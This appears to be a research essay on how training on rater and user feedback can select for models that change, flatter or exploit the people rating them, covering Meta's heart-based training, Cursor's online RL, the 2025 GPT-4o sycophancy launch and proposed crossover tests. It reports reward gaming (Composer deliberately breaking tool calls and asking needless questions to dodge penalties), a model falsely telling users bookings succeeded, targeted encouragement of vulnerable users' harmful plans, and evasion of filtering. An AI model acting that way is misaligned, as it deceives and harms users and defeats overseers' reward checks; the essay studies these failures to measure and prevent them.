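Repeated retraining does not find the exaggerating model because each step treats the latest data as fixed, just as ordinary RLHF rounds treat their raters as fixed. A search that let each candidate model change its own coin and then compared the final errors would favour exaggeration. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. If raters barely change, influencing them would bring little benefit even in a process that rewarded it.

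"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, if an outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

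Their framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice gives the same data. This doesn't fit raters who remember earlier models. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the data depend on the population's previous state as well, and shows that this memory can make retraining unstable. In its example, the population's next value is 1 + εd + εθ, where *d* is its previous value, θ is the current model's prediction and ε is the strength of the response. The developer retrains by setting θ to the latest value. With ε = 0.6, each change is 1.2 times as large as the last, so the values diverge. Without the memory term, εd, the factor would be 0.6 and the values would settle.

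Forgetting can have the opposite effect. If raters in the loop with a restarted policy lose half of their acquired taste before each round, the share of answers with the feature levels off at about 0.28 instead of continuing to rise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops all assumptions about how the data depend on earlier models, and notes that the data may then have no well-defined limit.

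Brown and colleagues also consider leaving each model in place until the population has settled before retraining. For RLHF, this would mean letting raters get fully used to a policy before collecting the next labels. The process might be more stable, but the labels would contain as much of the policy's influence as possible. A developer who wants to know raters' original preferences should collect labels before the raters have adapted.

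Keeping old data can also help retraining reach a stable model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that training on the average of the last two rounds' data can do this in some cases where training on the latest data alone would not. In their setting, old data can affect whether and how quickly retraining settles, but it does not change the set of possible stable models.

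These theorems apply only loosely to language models. Most of them require loss functions with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. They also describe a single predictive model, whereas RLHF uses a reward model to predict ratings and a policy to generate answers. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict whether a particular pipeline will settle. A developer could check more directly by tracking, from one round to the next, the share of answers with a given feature and raters' taste for that feature on the anchor set.

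## Training directly on feedback from users

A developer can assign paid raters to models at random, have them judge an anchor set, and prevent them from discussing their ratings with each other. It has much less control over its users, but their reactions cost almost nothing and it can collect enormous numbers of them. At least three companies have described training models on these reactions.

### How users differ from paid raters

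Unlike contractors, who are paid to return, users return by choice. A user who dislikes an assistant's confident tone can leave, and later feedback won't include their disapproval. Suppose half of 1,000 equally active users give a thumbs-up to 16% of the assistant's answers and the other half to 8%, for an average of 12%. If 200 of the less satisfied users leave, the average rises to 13%, even though nobody's taste has changed.

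The users who stay may build up trust and habits. After a year of mostly good answers, someone may stop checking them and give a thumbs-up to a mistake they would have caught in their first week. Users also usually react to one response at a time, so if they become more generous overall, the effect does not cancel out as it would if they were comparing two responses.

The policy also has more information about a user than about a contractor. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages contain clues about what will please that person. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, give it similar clues.

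### One heart per thousand messages

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of training a chatbot on users' reactions. It used the "love reaction", a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

The researchers built a dataset of a million responses, raising the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Most people never react, so a 0 rarely means dislike. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the chance that a response would get a heart.

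Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a language model. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models that had learned from paid annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a test on the live product, the company assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

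| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The first version received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the second 1,100 and the third 1,280. The second version's gain over the first has a p-value of 0.034, but this assumes that every prompt is independent. One person can send many prompts, so the gain is less certain than the p-value suggests. A design effect of 1.2 would make it non-significant, while the third version's 28% gain would remain significant up to a design effect of almost 9.

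The version with the strongest weight also often signed off affectionately, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", sometimes in several replies in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart when a chat ends well, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. They had learned when people give hearts, which a model can do without changing the people.

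Some of the 28% could still come from users who gave hearts more readily after spending time with a warmer chatbot. The test compared overall rates, so it couldn't separate this effect from users immediately liking the replies. But training didn't reward the effect. The reward model had learned from earlier reactions and scored one response at a time. For each prompt, the method generated four responses and trained on the one with the highest score. Any sign in the conversation that the user was generous with hearts would tend to raise all four scores without affecting which response was chosen.

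The reward model's record is weak evidence that users' taste in replies did not drift much. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Its predictions should have been worse if users' taste had shifted a great deal over those versions. The correlation would not reveal whether users had become more generous with hearts in general, because that would affect both groups in each test.

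### Updates every few hours

Cursor, an AI code editor, trained two of its models on user behaviour at a much faster pace. The product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt system for running agents under the new name, so the training loops may have changed too.

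The first loop trained Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

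$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). This is more consistent with the model having learned to hold back poor suggestions than with users having become more willing to accept anything.

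Habits could still cause drift. Suppose programmers get used to pressing Tab, and their chance of accepting a certain kind of suggestion rises from 20% to 30%. The expected reward for showing it rises from −0.05 to +0.05, so the model starts to show suggestions that it used to withhold. If those suggestions strengthen the habit, the drift grows.

The speed of the updates does not settle whether Tab's training also rewards the model for *creating* the habit. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, as REINFORCE does, and ordinary REINFORCE learners passed the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues nearly every time. Each suggestion gets credit for its own acceptance and perhaps for that of a few later suggestions. Cursor also trains each update on data from the current checkpoint because the method requires it. This incidentally avoids the false preferences that can come from pooling single-response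 feedback across rounds.

Cursor's other loop trained Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on benchmarks and releases it. User feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor has not published the reward formula. In a test of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

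Composer learned to exploit the scoring in two ways:

- **Broken tool calls.** The pipeline discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose and so escape a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it could not lose points for code that it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

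Neither trick depended on changing the users. Both would have worked equally well on a programmer who had never used Composer, because the flaw was in how the pipeline converted behaviour into reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model fails them, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. This is a good argument about broken tool calls, but it is weaker for a model that gradually lowers its users' expectations or gets them out of the habit of checking its code, because those users would complain less and the reward would rise.

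Even Cursor doesn't train on user feedback alone. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, along with written hints about how the model should have acted. Users' acquired tastes have less influence on a model that learns mostly from tasks with automatic tests.

### Permission to use data and evidence of reward

Most other companies' privacy policies establish only that the company *may* use people's data, though they are often read as proof that it trains on user ratings. A developer can use a conversation as a source of prompts, as text to imitate or as material for paid reviewers without the user's reaction affecting which responses the model learns to produce. Training a model to imitate only the replies that got a thumbs-up is a borderline case, because the thumbs-up is then in effect a reward.

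OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the company added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI said such a signal is often useful, so the episode is no reason to think it has stopped using one. It has not said publicly how much weight the signal has in its 2026 models.

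User data also reach OpenAI's training through contractors who rate replies in real chats. According to Черкесова's Russian news report, *Подрядчики OpenAI читают переписки пользователей ChatGPT*, the contractors do not see users' names, and a model is supposed to remove personal details first, though some may remain. Here the contractor's judgment becomes the label, so a user's habits can affect it only through what the user wrote.

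The public evidence shows at most that Anthropic and Google may use feedback to improve their models. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether reactions serve as a reward. Anthropic stores the entire conversation when someone clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and its privacy pages list the kinds of chats it may use to improve its models. Winsome Marketing's *You Turned Off Training—But Thumbs-Up Still Sends Your Data* claims that Gemini's feedback button works similarly, but it is a marketing blog post and a poor basis for conclusions about Google's training.

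The evidence for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is mixed. Cursor clearly used feedback as reward, but for its own models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as "trained alongside Cursor", and in a post copied by Backlist, Elon Musk wrote that a Grok base model had received a lot of Cursor data before its reinforcement learning began, which is use as training data rather than as reward. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle for Grok 4.20 in which xAI collected user feedback, trained on it and tested the result on users. If that is accurate, Grok had one of the fastest loops of any general chatbot, but the account is second-hand and doesn't establish how feedback entered training.

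### What a model can learn from exploitable users

Williams and colleagues tested what such training could teach a model if some users reward bad behaviour. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each iteration:

1. The current model talked with a sample of simulated users.
2. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
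3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on both groups with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for gambling, drinking or theft, and the model learned to give it. After training, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling the pharmacy's medication was a temporary loan.

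Since most people would presumably not reward such advice, the researchers also varied the share of users who would. Even when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An average over all users can therefore look acceptable even when a small group receives dangerous replies.

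Neither remedy was reliable. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better overall. In the booking setting, however, the model switched from lying to a behavior that was harder to catch, talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

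These results are strong evidence that feedback training can discover and target weaknesses that users already have. They do not show a model gaining from a lasting change it caused in a user. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from profiles that another model had written. If the same profile came up again, it started from the same text, with no trace of the earlier conversation. Williams and colleagues also make this distinction, calling the behaviour "feedback gaming" and keeping "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values.

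One of their settings does contain influence on a small scale. Users asked whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. Those who then tried it had a good experience and rated the model's next reply more highly. Because the score for a conversation was the average over both turns, the first reply got credit for the second rating, and the model learned to leave out the risks. All four conditions can hold here, but only within a single episode. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding harmful choices in this way is unrealistic.

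A small extension could test for carry-over by having the same simulated user return for a series of conversations, becoming more dependent on the model each time it encouraged dependence. Training would reward one group of models for each conversation separately and another group for the whole series. If only the second group learned to make users dependent even though this lowered their early ratings, that would be selection for influence.

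### Memory held by the product

Many assistants keep notes on their users and read them in later conversations. This product memory is separate from rater state, because the company stores it outside the user's head, but it can also carry the effect of an old response into a new rating. It can also last longer, since a note stays until someone deletes or rewrites it, while a taste the user picked up from a response may fade in a month. Suppose an assistant praises a user's business plan and saves a note that she is a gifted entrepreneur. Six months later she has forgotten the chat, but the note still makes replies more flattering, and she gives them more thumbs-ups.

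In the therapy experiment, each conversation began with such notes, covering the user's age, job, history and character. The notes of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Because this could have made targeting too easy, Williams and colleagues tried other versions in which half of the users were vulnerable. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit those who liked red. In another, there were no notes and both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to work out the difference from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. The model can therefore target users without memory, though memory can save it from having to learn about a person afresh.

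There is little evidence from real products. OpenAI has seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but has seen no sign that it does so broadly.

Memory can meet the condition that an effect must last, but it often fails the condition that the gain must go to the policy that caused it. A new version of an assistant normally reads the notes its predecessor left. If a company tests two versions on the same users, both benefit equally from the note about the gifted entrepreneur, unless one is better at using it. A competitor's product starts without the notes, so a user who compares the two products may prefer the familiar assistant for what it has stored, even if the competitor's model is better.

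Memory can also persist without reaching training. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and model improvement, so a user can leave memory on and turn model improvement off. Their saved notes then shape every reply, but their reactions stay out of training unless they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A developer could measure how memory affects thumbs-up rates by hiding the notes from the model in a random half of conversations, with users' consent, and comparing the two halves. Any further change in a user's thumbs-up rate since they joined must come from something else, such as their own habits or a better model. Temporary chats, which do not use memory, are a poor substitute because people choose when to open one, perhaps for unusual or sensitive questions.

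### Longer delays and rewards for returning

The delay before feedback arrives, the time between updates and the span over which training assigns credit are separate quantities. They vary widely among the systems that have disclosed them:

| System | Signal | Delay | Time between updates | Span of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's experiment | Heart on a reply | Not published, can be immediate | No fixed schedule; one run takes 1–2 days | One response |
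| Tab | Suggestion accepted or rejected | Probably seconds | 1.5–2 hours | One suggestion, perhaps a few more |
| Composer | Reactions to the model's work | Usually under an hour | As little as 5 hours | Not published |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Not published, can be immediate | Five major updates in about a year | Not published |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated rating | None | One training iteration | One or two turns |

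Short intervals between updates let a model respond quickly to changes in its users, but they do not extend credit to later conversations. In every row where the span of credit is known, it ends long before a habit or a change of taste could form.

Companies have reasons to extend the period that user feedback covers. In its first statement on the withdrawn GPT-4o update, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Cursor expects coding agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but more informative. The user's final verdict would then affect the reward for everything the agent had told them during those hours, including any reassurance that discouraged them from checking the code. Cursor is also considering versions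 of Composer for particular organisations. A version that learned from one company's programmers would depend on a small, stable group of raters who all used the same model.

Retention, meaning whether a user comes back, is the most obvious long-term signal. Han and colleagues did not reward it, but it influenced which signal they chose. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These correlations may not be causal, because people who already like a chatbot are likely both to react warmly and to return. The researchers name retention and trust as goals for future training.

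Rewarding retention could correct some of the faults of immediate feedback, partly because useful answers bring people back. Han and colleagues suspect that the affectionate sign-offs earned heart reactions at the expense of long-term engagement. A chatbot that kept saying goodbye would presumably do badly if it were rewarded for retention.

But dependence also brings users back, and a count of returning users doesn't show which of them return for that reason. Suppose a plain answer has a 12% chance of a thumbs-up, while a warmer one that encourages the user to rely on the assistant has an 11% chance but makes the user 0.1 percentage points more likely to return next week. If only thumbs-ups count, training favours the plain answer. If a return is worth more than ten thumbs-ups, training favours the warm answer because of its lasting effect on the user. The fourth condition then holds for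 individual responses, because the warm answer gets credit for the habit it created and the plain answer does not.

A developer would need a separate measure to counter this. OpenAI already scores its models on whether they avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score rose from 0.507 for an August version to 0.976 for an October version. This test covers one known form of dependence, and a model could still gain from encouraging others.

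Present training methods may also be too weak to exploit long horizons. When Williams and colleagues extended their conversations to up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Because the experiment used a small model from 2024, it gives little reassurance about current systems.

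Noise is a more lasting obstacle. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from individual responses, and the sample-size formula for independent labels shows why. Detecting a rise in thumbs-ups from 10% to 11% takes about 14,700 responses per group. Detecting that one response raised the chance of a return from 50% to 50.1% takes about 3.9 million users per group. But if a model has that same small effect in each of 50 responses a week, and the effects add up, it could raise the return rate to 55%. A company comparing two whole models could detect that with only about 1,600 users per model.

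## Launch decisions based on user tests

Before a company replaces a model, it usually tries the new version on some of its users. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns people to the old or new version and compares how the two groups behave over several days. The results therefore include any change that each version causes in its users over those days, which a training update that scores responses within a single conversation leaves out.

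Suppose versions A and B are equally good, but A gradually makes its users more generous with thumbs-ups. The two would tie in a one-day test, but A would win a week-long test.

### How far launches resemble population-based training

Population-based training had a similar effect on the simple learners described earlier, which began to give up immediate reward once an outer process was copying the most successful of them. Launch decisions follow much the same steps, with some important differences:

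| Step | Population-based training | Launch decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Many learners train in parallel | Engineers build a few versions of a model |
| Exposure | Each learner stays in its own environment | Each version serves its own group of users |
| Score | Reward at the end of an interval | Ratings or use during the trial |
| Choice | A fixed rule keeps the highest scorers | People weigh the scores against other evidence |
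| Inheritance | Winners' weights replace losers' weights | The next version may start from an older model |
| Variation | Small random changes to settings | Changes that engineers choose |

In the experiments, failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection, whereas a company might test only a handful of versions a month. A launch test can favour a habit-forming version only if one is among the candidates, which is less likely when there are so few.

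A company also normally draws new random groups for each test. This spreads the people whom version A changed in the last test evenly across the next two candidates, much as context swapping does. But a launched model can change everybody, which helps any successor with a similar style. It also helps the launched model itself, which is normally one of the two models in the next test.

Testing on new users can reduce this advantage. In an early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on signals from users' behaviour and used it to discard weaker replies in Chai, a chatbot app. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The new users had no habits from Chai's earlier models, but any habits they formed during the test still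 counted in favour of the version they were using.

Human judgment can weaken or strengthen selection for influence. Staff may reject a version that users liked, which no fixed rule would do. They may also notice that a warm version won and make the next one warmer, which could be much faster than waiting for a random change to do so.

### Monthly launches at Meta

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Meta tested updates to its social chatbot on users. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025, about one a month. For each update, it typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, then compared the two groups over a week. Seven of the eight deployed versions increased both engagement breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) and engagement depth (how much its active users did). This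 result covers only models that Meta chose to deploy, so it doesn't show how often a candidate loses to the current model.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

In Meta's offline tests on prompts from real users, the reward model scored V12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually managed 50 to 65%. On internal traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to give kinds of answers that the reward model scored unreliably. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two figures, as a warning. User tests are worth keeping, because this one exposed a failure that the higher score alone would have hidden.

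Meta's recipe starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, rather than from the previous chatbot, so the next version did not have to inherit V12's faults through its weights. But conversations with the deployed chatbot supply prompts for its successor, and the reward models learn from a growing set of labels. Meta also carries successful methods forward. For example, it switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which had raised breadth by 1.52% in a user test.

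If a version got some people to chat much more, their conversations could affect later versions. Meta limits any one chatbot character to 3% of the conversations it samples, but Nie and colleagues list no similar limit per user among the main constraints, so heavy users may have more influence on the next model than occasional ones.

Meta is more cautious about using people's reactions as a direct reward. It predicts whether a user will continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but uses these predictions only to help rank responses for the model to imitate, because they were too easy to exploit as direct rewards. Like hearts, thumbs-ups often came at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and the predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. These precautions don't apply to the launch test, which measures engagement itself.

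The tests do not measure whether the users changed. Each result is an average for the week, so a version that people liked at once could get the same score as one they slowly became attached to. Before the public launch, Meta used a comparison that avoids part of this problem. Annotators saw replies from two versions at every turn, and the conversation continued with one of the two at random, regardless of which they preferred. Neither version could therefore gain an advantage by steering the conversation, whereas in an A/B test each version keeps any advantage its earlier replies create.

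Engagement depth is also hard to interpret because it excludes people who stop using the product, so it can rise just because lighter users leave. This can't fully explain the results for V11 or V14, because losing users would have lowered breadth, which rose.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When deciding whether to launch a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable user test than to its own testers' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI picked the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Users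 preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The update combined several changes, including the added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, fresher training data and changes to memory. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Offline tests generally looked good, but the launch process included no test for flattery.

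Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against positive test results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, GG, from late March, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

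The episode is strong evidence that a user test can favour a model that flatters people, but much weaker evidence that the model won by changing them, since much of its appeal may have been immediate. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed its users millions of times a day. Prerelease versions with a lot of this training did little better on science and reasoning, but an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. Some of those visitors may already have liked ChatGPT's style, but they had not spent weeks with the new version, so it had had little chance to change them.

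A single conversation may be enough to make people want to return. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they were right, trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. This is a change in rater state, but a measurement taken just after a conversation does not show whether people actually return or how long the change lasts.

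Users could have returned to HH more often because they liked its answers on the first day, because they formed habits during the trial, or both. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the Times investigation gives the length of the test or its results by day. A difference in return rates from the start would suggest immediate appeal, while one that grew during the test would be more consistent with the users themselves changing. Even then, they might also have been learning what the model did well.

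### Judging models over a longer period

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, announced a plan to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could correct a real fault in short tests, because people may tire of flattery or find out that the advice was bad. But it also gives a model more time to benefit from changing its users. Suppose a company compares three candidates with its current model by the share of users who say they are satisfied (the numbers are invented):

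| Candidate | Difference after one week | Difference after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters users | +3 points | −1 point |
| Gives better answers | +1 point | +2 points |
| Makes users dependent | 0 points | +4 points |

A one-week test leads to launching the flattering model, and a 12-week test leads to launching the one that makes people dependent, even though another model gives better answers. A longer test is better only if it also shows why users are satisfied.

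By August 2025, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. This sign is ambiguous because, in a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users, though this does not establish that the use caused them.

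OpenAI's later results mostly describe how its models behave. It reported that in early A/B tests, flattery was less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025, it added the tests for emotional reliance described earlier. In 2026, it published offline safety scores for updates to ChatGPT and said it would continue to monitor the same categories after launch. These measures can detect a model that flatters people or encourages reliance, but they cannot show whether people's standards or habits have changed.

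OpenAI had commercial reasons to care about engagement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to the Journal, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December, although OpenAI said it had adjusted training to keep those signals from becoming too powerful.

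GPT-4o may be the closest public case of a model being kept available because of its earlier effect on users. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend, and Altman restored it for paying subscribers. But some of these users may have preferred its warmth from the first conversation, and the switch had no randomly assigned comparison group. OpenAI later set its retirement for February 13, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day.

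### Moving both groups to the same model

A controlled switch could show whether a model won because its answers were better or because it changed its users. The company first runs an A/B test of models A and B for, say, four weeks, then moves both groups to a third model, C, on the same day and keeps collecting ratings. If A won only because its answers were better, its lead should disappear, since everyone now gets answers from C. If the groups still differ by more than chance would explain, the likely reason is the model each group used before.

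A company with enough users could also split each group in two after the fourth week, so that half of A's users move to B and half of B's users move to A. The rates of thumbs-ups in week five might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Model in the first four weeks | Now using A | Now using B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 13% |
| B | 13% | 12% |

An ordinary A/B test would compare only the people who stayed with one model, and A would win by 3 points, 15% to 12%. People who came from B had not been influenced by A, and they rate A only 1 point above B. Another point of the lead comes from general generosity, since people who came from A also rate B 1 point higher than people who came from B do. The remaining point is an extra preference for A among people who were already using it.

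That last point could come from an acquired taste for A or from the annoyance of having to change models. Moving everyone to C makes these easier to tell apart because both groups have to change models. C should be about equally different from A and B, or one group will find the change easier.

In a medical crossover trial, each patient takes two treatments in turn, and researchers try to keep the first from affecting the results of the second. Here the company wants to measure that carry-over. But some of it may be in the product's memory rather than in the user, so the company should get users' consent to hide earlier notes and conversations from C for both groups.

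Changed users may rate C lower than B's former users do, for example because they are used to constant praise and find C cold. This could still help A in a later test, because these users would mark down its rivals. The reaction might last only a few days, so the company should compare the groups immediately after the switch, a week later and a month later.

Some changes in users are also welcome. For example, A's users may have learned to write clearer requests, which would get them better answers from C. Asking both groups to judge an anchor set would remove this explanation. It would also show whether A had changed its users' taste for a particular feature or only made them more likely to give a thumbs-up in general.

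Dropout is harder to deal with, since people who dislike A may leave before the switch. The company should survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who left, and report how many replied. Suppose 85% of A's group reply and 60% of them are satisfied, while 95% of B's group reply and 57% of them are satisfied. A leads by 3 points among those who replied, but if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, only 51% of A's whole group is satisfied, compared with 54% of B's.

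Detecting a lasting difference between 60% and 62% satisfaction takes about 9,300 replies per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. If only a quarter of people reply, the company has to survey about 37,000 per group. A one-point difference would take four times as many. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this, but a small specialist product may not. Predicted reactions matched live results well in Meta's work on hearts, but they are no substitute because they are based on how users reacted in the past.

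The time required may be a bigger drawback than the expense of the survey. A month-long trial followed by a month of measurement is slow for a company that launches a new model every month, and it keeps some people on a worse model for longer. It would also be wrong to keep people on a version like HH after testers have raised concerns, just to find out how long its effects last.

An easier test needs only the company's records of who used which model. If A wins and launches, B's users move to A while A's users stay on it. Any difference in how the two groups rate A just after the launch must come partly from their different histories, although B's former users may also be reacting to A being new to them. The company has to compare the groups early, because B's former users will soon get used to A too.

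A rollback provides a cleaner comparison because both groups go back to the older model. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI could have compared people who had used HH during the test with people who had it only for the few days after launch. If the first group had still been more likely to return once everyone was back on GG, it would probably have meant that the longer exposure had changed them. OpenAI's two statements about the update do not report such a comparison.

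## Estimating and comparing the strength of selection

No developer appears to have published a controlled switch or a long anchor experiment, so the strength of selection for influence is unknown for every channel. A small model can still show which quantities matter and how they trade off. The parameter values below are illustrative.

### A model of one rater

Let *s*(*t*) be how far a rater's state has moved from its starting point by rating *t*. The policy either influences the rater with each response (*a* = 1) or does not (*a* = 0), and the state changes as follows:

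$$s(t+1) = \rho\, s(t) + \alpha a$$

Here ρ is the fraction of the change that survives until the next rating, and α is the amount that each influencing response adds. Every rating gains β*s*(*t*) points because the rater has changed. If the policy is influencing the rater, every rating also loses *c* points, because a response that encourages someone to rely on the assistant has less room for the answer.

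Suppose that ρ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. Half of any change then fades after about seven ratings. A policy that influences a new rater every time moves the state from 0 at the first rating to 0.1 at the second and 0.19 at the third, and eventually close to 1. The average state over *T* ratings is

$$\bar{s}_T = \frac{\alpha}{1-\rho}\left[1 - \frac{1-\rho^T}{T(1-\rho)}\right]$$

The average gain per rating, β times this state, is zero for *T* = 1, about 0.051 points for *T* = 7 and 0.160 for *T* = 50. Influencing raters gives a policy a net gain only if *c* is smaller than this amount. If *c* is 0.1 points, the policy has a net loss over seven ratings and a net gain over 50.

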